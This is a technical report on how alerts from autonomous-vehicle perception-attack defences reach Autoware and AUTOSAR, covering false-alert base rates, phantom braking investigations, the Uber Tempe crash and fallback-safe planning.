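In the example, the right manoeuvre depends on whether the vehicle 50 metres ahead is real. A car braking at 2 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop, so it would hit a real vehicle unless the software also reacted to the obstacle. Maximum braking would avoid the collision but is the wrong choice for a phantom. Choosing a safe way to stop is a separate problem from delivering the alert, but the method of delivery determines how much information the software has when it chooses.

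Autoware can also hold an error after its cause has disappeared. If an error lasts longer than a configured time, the graph latches it, so the error remains until a person or program resets it. In the documentation's example, the latch time is one second. A half-second error clears by itself, but a later 1.5-second error latches after its first second and remains until the reset.

A latch can prevent the car from repeatedly switching its response on and off, but it may not work with every detector. CUSUM alerts, for instance, can have gaps even during a continuous attack. If the defence reports OK in these gaps, each error may be too short to latch. Engineers could set the latch time to zero so that the first error latches, but a single false alert would then make autonomous mode unavailable until the reset.

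### Connecting a perception defence to Autoware

In this system, a perception defence can either supply a diagnostic status to the graph or request a manoeuvre directly.

To use the first route, an integrator has to write an adapter that converts the defence's output into a status, and decide which results count as a warning and which as an error. The integrator then has to add the status to the graph's configuration and make a driving function depend on it. Without that dependency, the alert may appear on a screen, but autonomous mode remains available.

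An alert's position in the graph determines which functions fail. If the alert belongs to the camera, every function that depends on the camera fails too. If the integrator also makes the comfortable stop depend on the camera, a camera alert rules out that manoeuvre and leaves the emergency stop available. The integrator also has to choose a latch time and a publication rate. ROS's standard helper library for diagnostics publishes once per second by default, which is slow enough on its own to miss the deadline in the example.

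The second route is the MRM request interface, which lets an application request a manoeuvre when it detects something abnormal. The application sends its name and a strategy. "Delegate" leaves the choice of manoeuvre to Autoware, and "cancel" withdraws that application's earlier request. Neither strategy lets the application choose a particular manoeuvre, so a defence cannot specifically request a comfortable stop.

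In the default implementation, the request also passes through the diagnostic graph, where a node reports an error while any application has an active request. The autonomous, local, remote and stop modes then become unavailable, and the manoeuvre begins. The standard graph already contains this error, so the integrator does not need to add a dependency.

The defence has to send "cancel" under the same name to end its request, so it needs a rule for deciding that the attack is over. Most of the detectors discussed so far have no such rule. The request also has no field for the suspect sensor, the kind of error or the detector's confidence. Both routes can turn an alert into a stop, but neither can tell the planner to slow down, keep a larger distance or rely less on one sensor. Engineers would have to define a new message for such a response and change the planner or the fusion software.

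### AUTOSAR's event chain

UN Regulation 155 is one reason carmakers need a way to detect and report intrusions. The AUTOSAR partnership's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) covers two software platforms, AUTOSAR Classic, which suits small control units, and AUTOSAR Adaptive, which suits more powerful computers. The standard uses the term "security sensor" for any software that reports a security event, so a perception defence would be one even though it is not a physical sensor.

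AUTOSAR has standardised event types for its own basic software, such as its communication modules. Application software can also report custom types, as a perception defence would. An event has a type number and can include a time, a count and context data specific to that event.

| Stage | What happens to the alert | Who can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Security sensor | The defence reports a security event | The intrusion detection manager |
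| Intrusion detection manager | The manager buffers and filters the event, which becomes a "qualified" event if it passes | The manager, which cannot interpret the context data |
| Security event memory | The control unit stores the qualified event | Workshop testers and others with access rights |
| Reporter | The reporter can add information such as the vehicle's location and forward the event | A security operations centre |
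| On-board application (Adaptive Platform only) | The manager passes the qualified event to the application | Programs that the manufacturer has authorised |

The context data could hold much of what a planner needs, including the suspect sensor, the kind of error and the detector's confidence. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024), which covers the Classic Platform, allows up to 1,500 bytes for this data. The manager does not interpret these bytes, so it cannot use them to determine whether an attack is taking place. The specification places that judgement, and any response, outside the manager, for example in a security operations centre.

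A stored event remains available when the vehicle has no network connection. The manager can also sign events cryptographically, which helps an investigator check that nobody has altered them. Both features are useful after a crash but do not affect the driving before it.

AUTOSAR does not specify the reporter, so each manufacturer decides what it adds to an alert and where it sends it. If the alert includes the vehicle's location, analysts who suspect a roadside attacker could warn other vehicles or alert the police. Warning nearby cars or roadside equipment directly would be faster, but the nine use cases behind AUTOSAR's requirements do not include this. The use cases cover collecting, filtering, storing, forwarding and protecting event data, and managing the configuration.

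### How filters delay and drop alerts

Some software reports security events at a very high rate, often during normal operation. The manager therefore applies up to four filters in the order defined by AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2025). Each event type can have its own settings, and an integrator can leave any filter out.

| Filter | What it does | Benefit for reporting | Risk for vehicle control |
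|---|---|---|---|
| Machine state | Drops events while the computer is in a listed state | Removes events that are irrelevant in that state | An alert disappears if the list includes a state in which the car can drive |
| Sampling | Forwards the first event and then every *n*th one | Reduces the volume of frequent events | If *n* = 3, the second and third alerts are lost even if they concern a different sensor |
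| Aggregation | Collects events during a fixed interval and forwards one event with a count | Saves data but preserves the total | The first alert has to wait until the interval ends |
| Threshold | Drops events until their total within an interval reaches a set number | Removes events that occur occasionally in normal operation | A short attack may never reach that number |

An example with invented settings shows the size of the delay. Suppose the defence reports ten alerts per second, the aggregation interval is one second and the threshold is ten events in five seconds. Both intervals run on a fixed schedule and do not restart when an attack begins. The first alert comes 0.3 seconds after both intervals start.

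- At 1.0 seconds, the aggregation filter forwards one event with a count of 7. The threshold filter drops it because the total is below 10.
- At 2.0 seconds, the aggregation filter forwards an event with a count of 10. The total is now 17, so the event passes and becomes a qualified event.

The qualified event appears 1.7 seconds after the first alert, by which time the car has travelled another 34 metres. This delay hardly matters to an analyst who reads the report an hour later, but the event arrives 0.9 seconds after the planner's deadline.

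Aggregation also removes detail. The combined event carries the context data and time of either the first or the last event in the interval, depending on the configuration. If the first alert concerned the LiDAR and the last concerned the camera, the combined event identifies only one of the two sensors. For a planner, the first event's time is more useful for determining when the attack began, while the last event better describes the current situation.

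After the filters, the manager can limit how many events or bytes it sends to the reporter in a given period, and it drops whatever exceeds the limit. This protects the vehicle's network from a flood of messages. Different event types share the limit, so a burst of minor events can use it up before a serious alert arrives. An attacker who can trigger harmless-looking events might do this on purpose.

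Events can also be lost earlier, when the manager's buffers are full. On the Classic Platform, an integrator can choose to drop the least severe events or the newest ones. AUTOSAR's specification accepts such losses when the system is overloaded. That is reasonable for a reporting system, because a few missing entries seldom change an analyst's view of an attack, but a controller that relies on a single alert cannot respond if that alert is dropped.

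An integrator can reduce these problems by leaving out the filters for perception alerts. The standard also has a reporting mode that bypasses the filters when the manager stores or reports an event. More events then use up the reporter's allowance, so settings that suit a controller make reporting harder.

### Delivery to an on-board application

Until November 2024, AUTOSAR's standard provided two destinations for a qualified event, local storage and the reporter. In release R24-11, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2024) added a third on that platform by letting applications on the vehicle register to receive qualified events. The manager calls a function in the registered application each time an event of the relevant kind qualifies. Only applications that the manufacturer has listed in the system's configuration may receive events.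 Delivery does not depend on the reporter, so the same event can go to both the application and the reporter.

The 2025 release, R25-11, keeps this interface. AUTOSAR scheduled the presentation of the next release for 3 December 2026 at its *Release Event R26-11* (2026), with security among the topics.

The function receives the event's type number and, where available, its context data and time, but not the number of alerts combined into it. If the aggregation filter has combined 17 alerts into one event, the application cannot distinguish that event from a single alert unless the context data contains the number. The application receives events only after the filters, although the specification applies the rate limits only to events sent to the reporter.

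The interface makes an on-board response possible, but the specification does not define what the receiving application should do with an event. An application that only adds the event to another log still complies with the standard. The function returns no value, so the manager has no confirmation that anything happened. To slow the car after a perception alert, engineers would have to write the receiving application, agree with the defence's developers on a format for the context data, connect the application to the planner and decide what the planner should do.

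Engineers at Bosch and researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a further step between the event and the response (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues, 2024, *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). They point out that AUTOSAR's manager can filter events but cannot confirm that an intruder is present. In their design, the qualified events go to detection engines, which compare combinations of events with known attack patterns. A match becomes an "intrusion event". Another module then assesses its severity and suggests a reaction based on how safety-critical the affected control unit is.

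The design also sends the result to the other control units in the vehicle, not only to the security operations centre, warning them that one unit may be compromised. Each can then reject data from that unit or enter a degraded mode with limited functions. This comes closer to a response than AUTOSAR's standard does, because the units that use the data can act on the warning without waiting for an analyst.

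Much of the work would remain for perception alerts. Kalli Valappil and colleagues leave the module that suggests reactions to future work. Their main example is an attack in which intruders entered a Tesla through its Wi-Fi connection and took over one control unit after another. This kind of intrusion leaves a series of traces in software, such as a blocked system call or a failed signature check, which a detection engine can match against a pattern. An attacker can shine a laser at a LiDAR without breaking into any control unit, so the perception defence's alert may be the only security event the attack produces.

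## False alarms and the case for holding an alert back

If a perception defence can trigger a car's brakes, its false alerts can make the car brake unnecessarily. Attacks on moving cars are probably very rare, so even a detector that does well in published tests could raise hundreds of thousands of false alerts for each real one. This is a serious argument for logging alerts without changing how the car drives.

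### How many alerts would be real

The argument depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. The calculation below uses PercepGuard's published accuracy and two assumptions made up for illustration.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracks that the detector checks | 100 per driving hour | Assumption |
| Attacks | One per 100,000 driving hours, each affecting one track | Assumption |
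| False positive rate | 5% of harmless tracks | PercepGuard |
| True positive rate | 99% of attacked tracks | PercepGuard |

A car that checks 100 tracks an hour with a 5% false positive rate gets five false alerts an hour, or about 500,000 over 100,000 hours. In that time there is one attack, which the detector will almost certainly catch.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that any particular alert is real. If *a* is the share of tracks that an attacker has tampered with, *d* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

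Pr(attack | alert) = *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*))

Here *a* is one in 10 million, so the probability that an alert is real is about two in a million. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one attack every ten days and 50,000 false alerts a day.

A better true positive rate hardly helps, because raising it from 99% to 100% would not remove any of the 500,000 false alerts. Even to reach one false alert per real attack, with half of all alerts false, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 10 million tracks, which is 500,000 times lower than PercepGuard's. Showing that a detector had reached this rate would also be hard. By a standard statistical rule, engineers would need about 30 million harmless tracks with no false alerts to be 95% confident of it, or 300,000 hours of driving at 100 tracks an hour.

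The two assumptions could be wrong by a wide margin without changing the conclusion. If attacks were 1,000 times more common, there would still be 500 false alerts for each real one. At PercepGuard's false positive rate, real alerts would be as common as false ones only if attackers struck five times an hour. A car on a busy street may track far more than 100 objects an hour, which would produce even more false alerts.

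But the base rate can be much higher in a particular place. Suppose several cars have just reported an attack at one junction, and one track in 100 there is now under attack. With the same detector and settings, about one alert in six at that junction would then be real.

### Waiting for several detections in a row

The usual way to reduce false alerts is to wait until a detector has found the same problem in several consecutive checks. Suppose a hypothetical detector checks each object ten times a second and wrongly flags a harmless object in 5% of checks (PercepGuard's 5% is per track). If the errors are independent, the probability of six in a row is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. With 100 tracks an hour and one set of six checks per track, the car would raise a false alert about once every 640,000 hours.

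The false positive rate is higher for longer tracks. A car that follows an object for ten seconds makes 100 checks, and a run of six errors could begin at any of 95 points, which raises the rate by a factor of up to 95. Requiring a seventh consecutive detection cuts the rate by a factor of 20, to below one in 10 million tracks.

The larger problem is that errors are rarely independent. A picture of a person on the back of a bus looks like a person in every frame, and low sun dazzles the camera for as long as the car faces it. In a simple model, each wrong detection is followed by another with probability *q*. The probability of *k* wrong detections in a row is then 0.05 × *q*^(*k* − 1). The table shows how many detections the filter must require to get below one false alert in 10 million tracks, again with one run per track. The delay is the time from the first detection to the last.

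| Chance that an error repeats (*q*) | Detections required | Delay | Distance travelled at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 6 | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| 50% | 20 | 1.9 s | 38 m |
| 90% | 126 | 12.5 s | 250 m |

In the earlier example of a possible stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead, the car has about 0.8 seconds to decide whether to brake. A filter that requires six detections fits within that time, but the other two take too long. If the designers keep the six-detection filter and *q* is really 90%, the car still gets about three false alerts an hour, down from five.

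PercepGuard's results suggest that many false detections persist. It already combines evidence from about five frames before it compares an object's movement with its class, so the 5% of harmless tracks it flags still look wrong after several frames.

The filter can also miss attacks. If each check catches an attack 99% of the time, independently of the others, six checks in a row will all catch it 94% of the time. At 86% per check, this falls to 40%. But an attack that lasts only one frame seldom affects the driving. Man and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can sustain a misclassification over consecutive frames, which gives the filter more chances to detect the attack.

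Checking an alert against a second source of evidence may be more useful than checking the same source again. Two detectors that use different sensors, each with a 5% false positive rate and independent errors, would both flag a harmless track 0.25% of the time. Requiring both to agree would still give 25,000 false alerts for each real attack, but would add little or no delay. Fog or heavy rain could disturb both sensors at once, which would again make the errors correlated.

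### Braking controllers in simulation

The same trade-off appears in emergency braking software, even without a perception defence. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, point out that designers of such controllers implicitly assume that perception errors are rare, brief and largely uncorrelated over time. An attacker can violate all three assumptions.

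The team simulated two simple rule-based controllers. The emergency braking controller acts when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and the adaptive cruise control keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead. In 720 runs without injected errors, the car braked hard only for real hazards, and the team reports no collisions in motorway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles.

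The researchers then repeated the scenarios with errors in the list of detected objects. They chose errors that resemble the known effects of LiDAR attacks, but they did not carry out any attacks or simulate them in the laser data. The results therefore show how these controllers react to such errors, but not how often an attacker could produce them.

| Injected error | Result without safeguards | Safeguard | Result with that safeguard |
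|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle disappears for more than 0.4 s on a motorway | Collision in 27.3% of runs | Slow down when perception becomes unstable | Collision in 9.4% of runs |
| Phantom obstacle on a motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | Require the obstacle in three consecutive frames | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops in tests with phantoms |
| Object appears and disappears in consecutive frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | Limit how quickly braking can change | Problem eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs |

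The collisions happened after the lead vehicle reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds.

The phantoms caused no collisions themselves, but the braking left a gap of less than 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs. In 72.6% of the runs with false emergency braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which probably explains much of the benefit of waiting for three frames. An attacker who can sustain a phantom longer would get past that safeguard.

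With all three safeguards on, collisions across the scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. The main drawback of a rule like the three-frame rule is that it delays braking for real obstacles, and the paper does not report that delay separately. It does report that slowing down when perception becomes unstable increased average travel time by 6.8%.

None of these safeguards uses an alert from a perception defence. They respond to unstable detections, whatever the cause, so a car can react usefully to doubtful perception without first confirming an attack. A steady, plausible phantom would not trigger them, but a separate defence might still catch it.

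### The one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated driving system was in control. Uber had designed the system to delay its reaction to an emergency because the company was concerned about false alarms. The report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in detail how the delay worked.

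The system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected an emergency, it started a one-second period called "action suppression". During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, but did not brake for the hazard. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene if necessary, but the system did not warn them when the period began.

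| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It predicted that a bicycle would be fully in the SUV's path, could no longer steer around it and began action suppression |
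| 0.2 s | Action suppression ended, and the system sounded a warning and began to slow the SUV gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The delay used up almost all the remaining time, but the system had already lost more than four seconds for other reasons. Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road. The controllers that Ganiuly and colleagues tested have a similar weakness, because they treat a vehicle that reappears as a new one.

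Judging by its recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when action suppression began. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the SUV would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Even after the delay, the system did not apply its maximum braking, because its designers allowed this only if it could prevent the collision entirely.

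The design relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object is reclassified, and to apply the maximum allowed braking even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

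Uber's action suppression applied to ordinary hazards, and nobody had attacked the vehicle's sensors, but a filter on security alerts can fail in the same way. A fixed delay stays the same length however little time is left to respond, and relying on a person during the delay is dangerous if that person hasn't been told about the problem. If Uber's system had sounded its warning at the start of the one-second delay, the operator would have had a little longer to react.

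### Investigations of unexpected braking

Cars that brake when there is nothing ahead illustrate the risk of acting on false alerts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several cases. These investigations concerned ordinary driving, without sensor attacks or alerts from a perception defence, but a planner that brakes for false alerts would cause similar braking.

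The Tesla investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed it. Drivers typically reported that, at high speed with adaptive cruise control on, their cars had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 reported incidents and identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

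NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The largest Honda case has involved more reported harm. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of automatic emergency braking in CR-V and Accord cars, about 3 million vehicles according to Carrier Management (2024), to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. NHTSA's document opening the analysis lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to the alleged defect. GearCrushers, a motoring website, described the investigation as still open in 2026.

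Honda has since changed the software in some of these cars. On 24 July, Blank's *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that programming issues in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs meant that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur". A week later, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) said the update improves the driver's experience by changing when, or how strongly, the assistance system slows the car. Owners sued over the same behaviour, but a jury decided in Honda's favour, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Honda argued that its braking system still helps to reduce rear-end collisions.

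A second Honda investigation covers an estimated 295,125 Insight and Passport vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, on the website CarComplaints, lists the investigation as pending, with no recall. The reports include three alleged crashes and two alleged injuries.

These figures depend on who chose to complain, so they are not collision rates for false braking. NHTSA noted that complaints about Teslas coincided with media coverage and with the opening of the investigation. Still, the figures suggest that most false braking ends without a crash when a driver can override it and following traffic has enough room.

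A car without a driver lacks the first of these protections. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into 500 vehicles with Zoox's automated driving system after two of them braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind, suffering minor injuries. In a later request to Zoox for more information, also reported by Claims Journal, the agency said the risk was particularly acute for people behind the vehicle, who could not reasonably anticipate the braking. At five false alerts an hour, braking hard for each one would expose those people to this risk many times a day.

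### Stops that an attacker can trigger

Ordinary traffic can set off false alerts by accident, but an attacker can also set one off deliberately. If a car stops whenever its perception defence raises an alert, the attacker can choose where it stops.

An over-cautious planner might give up a manoeuvre that it could safely complete, even without a sensor attack. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a tool that looks for such cases. It adds harmless objects to a simulated traffic scene, such as boxes beside the road or parked bicycles, and moves them until the planner's decision changes. It gives the planner the correct position and size of every object, so any failure comes from the planning software.

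The tool found nine flaws in three planners, two from versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from an older version of Autoware. Seven of the flaws could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before boxes that were outside its lane and was still there half an hour later. The lane was empty, but the planner's safety margin around obstacles was so wide that it found no acceptable path.

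Most of these rules had a sensible purpose, such as keeping a safe distance, but an attacker can exploit a predictable reaction. Wan and colleagues note that someone could make a vehicle stop on a motorway exit ramp, where following vehicles may not be able to react in time, or block the road outside a fire station. They also describe a Waymo vehicle that got stuck near traffic cones for more than ten minutes. Remote staff tried twice to help but made the problem worse, and the company had to send people to the scene.

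If a car stopped on every alert, attackers could exploit that predictable reaction, perhaps more easily than they can make an ordinary planner brake for a phantom object. A phantom usually has to pass through sensor fusion and tracking and appear in the vehicle's path, whereas an attacker can trigger an alert just by disturbing a sensor enough to set off the defence. Even an unsuccessful attack could therefore stop the car. If the alert latches in Autoware, the stop could last long after the disturbance ends.

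However, ignoring the alert does not prevent attackers from stopping the car. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) created LiDAR phantoms that triggered false emergency braking in a real test vehicle running Autoware. No perception defence had initiated the braking. They showed that the same method can also hide real objects from the LiDAR, which is more dangerous.

The table compares the two simplest policies, assuming that the defence detects each attack in time.

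| Situation | Alert goes only to the log | Car stops on every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker creates a phantom ahead | The car brakes for the phantom | The car stops |
| Attacker hides a real vehicle ahead | The car may hit the vehicle | The car stops, and may avoid the collision |
| Attacker only disturbs a sensor | The car drives normally | The car stops |
| False alert in ordinary traffic | The car drives normally | The car stops |

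The log-only policy is better in the last two rows, and false alerts in ordinary traffic are by far the most common case. But it gives no protection when an attacker creates a phantom or hides a vehicle. A forced stop is also usually less harmful than a collision with a hidden vehicle, although the difference is smaller if the car stops in fast traffic.

### Holding back the brakes without discarding the alert

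The base-rate calculation shows that, at published false positive rates, a single alert is too weak a reason to brake hard or stop in a traffic lane. That does not justify always withholding the alert from the planner, because the harm from a false alert depends on how the car responds. If the car drives slightly slower for ten seconds after each of five false alerts in an hour, it spends less than a minute at reduced speed, but few passengers would accept five emergency stops an hour.

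A mild response can also give the car more time to gather evidence. In the example with the stationary vehicle, a car that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared from the first alert can wait about 1.3 seconds, instead of 0.8, before it has to brake firmly. A detector that runs ten times a second can make five more checks in the extra half second. If the possible vehicle is 70 metres ahead, gentle braking extends the wait from about 1.8 to 3.3 seconds.

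The extra time is limited, and correlated errors may leave the evidence ambiguous when it runs out. A filter on alerts therefore needs a time limit that depends on the distance to the possible hazard, and a rule for what the car does if the evidence is still unclear when the limit is reached. Uber's system had a fixed limit, and when the hazard was still there at the end of it, the car had too little road left for any useful action.

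## Stopping safely after an alert

Confirming an alert is only part of the delay before a car begins to slow down. It also takes time to detect the attack, pass on the message, plan the stop and build up brake pressure. On a fast road these delays leave little time to work out a safe way to stop, so some planners prepare a fallback, an alternative way of driving or stopping, before anything goes wrong.

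### From the attack to standstill

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when an attack begins. If the delays before the brakes take effect add up to *t*, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

and it comes to a standstill after *t* + *v*/*a*. The table works this out for a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. All the delays are assumptions, though 0.4 seconds for detection is close to the delay that Xu and colleagues measured for PercepGuard.

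| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 0.4 s | 12 m |
| Filtering and passing on the message | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Waiting for the next planning cycle | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Brake lag | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Braking | 7.5 s | 112.5 m |
| Total | 8.4 s | 139.5 m |

The car travels 27 metres before it begins to slow down. If a filter like AUTOSAR's aggregation held the message for one more second, the car would need 169.5 metres and 9.4 seconds to stop. It would then hit a stationary vehicle 139.5 metres ahead at about 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h), unless it braked harder, whereas without the extra second it would just stop in time.

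The car also has to steer while it stops. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that braked with its wheels straight would end up more than 6 metres off its path, nearly two lane widths. The car therefore needs a usable estimate of its position in the lane for another 7.5 seconds, and the attacker may have falsified that estimate. A defence such as LD3 compares two estimates of this position, so the car may still have a sound one to steer by, if it can identify which one is sound.

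*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, warns that even after detecting a failure, planners may not have enough time to find a new safe path, because they have less information to plan with.

### The Simplex pattern

One long-established solution is to keep a second, simpler controller ready. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe this design, known as Simplex. It has three parts:

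- A normal controller, which may be complex or use machine learning, drives the vehicle most of the time.
- A trusted controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, can keep the vehicle safe but may drive slowly or just stop.
- A switch monitors the vehicle's state and gives control to the trusted controller when a safety condition is at risk.

In a car, the safety conditions might be minimum distances to other vehicles and to the edge of the road, and a minimum time to collision. The switch has to act early enough for the trusted controller to keep the car safe.

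Switching to a trusted controller works well against mistakes in the normal controller, but a sensor attack can affect both controllers and the switch at once. Suppose an attacker shifts the car's estimated position one metre to the left, so the normal controller steers one metre too far to the right. The switch calculates the margin to the road edge from the same false position and detects no problem. Even if an alert triggers the switch, the trusted controller makes the same steering error.

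Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, identify this assumption in a wider group of methods called safety filters, which override a controller's commands only when necessary. Existing filters assume either perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state or an estimate of known accuracy, but may have neither when a learned perception model fails.

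A switch also reacts only to the conditions it checks. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without any protection. Their monitor also checked whether the mission was still possible, which raised the success rate to 73%. A Simplex switch would likewise need a separate input for security alerts, although this study tested faulty commands rather than sensor attacks.

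### Fallback-safe model predictive control

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone's method prepares a fallback that does not depend on the perception system. It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner uses a model of the vehicle to choose a sequence of future actions, carries out only the first, then plans again.

The method needs three things from its designers. The first is a set *E* that bounds ordinary perception error. Perception counts as faulty when the difference between the true state *x* and the estimate *x̂* falls outside *E*. The second is a fallback measurement *y*, such as speed from wheel sensors, that stays accurate when perception fails. The third is a recovery region *X*_R, a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain using only *y*. For an aircraft on a runway, this could be every stopped position on it.

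Each planning cycle then works as follows:

1. The planner receives the estimate *x̂* and the fallback measurement *y*.
2. It looks for a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan may use only *y*.
3. It calculates every state that the fallback plan could lead to, given the permitted perception error and disturbances such as wind.
4. It rejects any pair of plans whose fallback could leave the safe states or fail to reach the recovery region in time.
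5. The vehicle carries out the shared first action, and the planner stores the rest of the fallback.
6. If the monitor raises an alarm in the next cycle, the vehicle follows the stored fallback to the recovery region and stays there. Otherwise, the planner starts again.

In symbols, let *u* be the normal plan, *u*^F the fallback plan and *R*_k the set of states that the vehicle could be in after *k* steps of the fallback. If *X* is the set of safe states, the planner requires

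*R*_k(*x̂*_t, *u*^F) ⊆ *X* for *k* = 0, 1, …, *T*

*R*_(T+1)(*x̂*_t, *u*^F) ⊆ *X*_R

*u*_t(*x̂*_t) = *u*^F_t(*y*_t)

The first line keeps the whole fallback safe, and the second makes it end in the recovery region. The third makes the normal plan and the fallback share their first action, so that taking one step of the normal plan does not rule out the fallback. Another condition keeps the fallback's commands within the vehicle's physical limits.

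These constraints affect normal driving too. Suppose a car has confirmed only the next 100 metres of road as clear. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it must not exceed about 28 metres per second to be able to stop in that distance, or 25 if it also allows for the 0.9 seconds of delay in the table. If the planner works out its fallback only after the alarm, the car might already be going too fast.

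Sinha and colleagues show this effect with a simulated drone that has to cross a busy road. If its vision fails, it must land on either side of the road but not on it. A planner that looked for a landing path only after the failure had to land on the road. The fallback-safe planner kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a feasible path to the far side.

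### What the guarantee requires

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a valid pair of plans at the start, the vehicle will always stay within its safe states and physical limits. The proof assumes that the monitor raises an alarm by the first step at which perception becomes faulty, that the fallback measurement remains accurate, and that disturbances stay within known limits.

A late alarm is a problem because the planner has been computing its fallbacks from false data. If an attacker hides a stationary vehicle and the alert comes 0.4 seconds later, the latest stored fallback is based on a clear road. A fallback from before the attack would account for the stationary vehicle, but it starts from a position and speed that the car no longer has.

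The deadline depends on when the error leaves the permitted set, which may be after the attack starts. If an attacker gradually shifts the car's estimated position, a detector may catch the shift while the error is still small enough for the planner to tolerate. A phantom or hidden vehicle can make the error large in a single frame, which leaves the detector almost no time.

To limit missed alarms, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor with recorded faults. An existing detector gives each observation an anomaly score. The team records a set of runs and collects the score from the first faulty step of each run that has a fault. The monitor then compares each new score with the collected scores using conformal prediction, a statistical method.

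For example, suppose there are 49 recorded faults and the designers choose a risk tolerance *δ* of 8%. The monitor raises an alarm if the new score is higher than at least four of the 49 recorded scores. If future faults resemble the recorded ones, it misses at most 10% of them, the 8% tolerance plus 1/50 for the limited number of recordings. For the whole system, the guarantee is

Pr(the vehicle stays safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − *δ* − 1/(|*A*| + 1) − TV

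Here |*A*| is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the first faults in actual use differ from the recorded ones.

The last term severely weakens the guarantee against attackers. Faults recorded in rain and snow are weak evidence about a laser attack, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for faults with unusually low scores. TV could then be close to 1, and the formula would guarantee nothing. An attacker might also tamper with the fallback measurement, as in the PercepGuard tests that included attacks on the speed sensor.

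Very low risk tolerances also require many recorded faults. The monitor needs at least 1/*δ* − 1 of them to do better than raising an alarm every time. That is nine faults for a tolerance of 10%, and almost a million for a tolerance of one in a million.

### The aircraft-taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at constant speed and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The team had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In the tests, rain or snow could start during a run, or night could reduce visibility.

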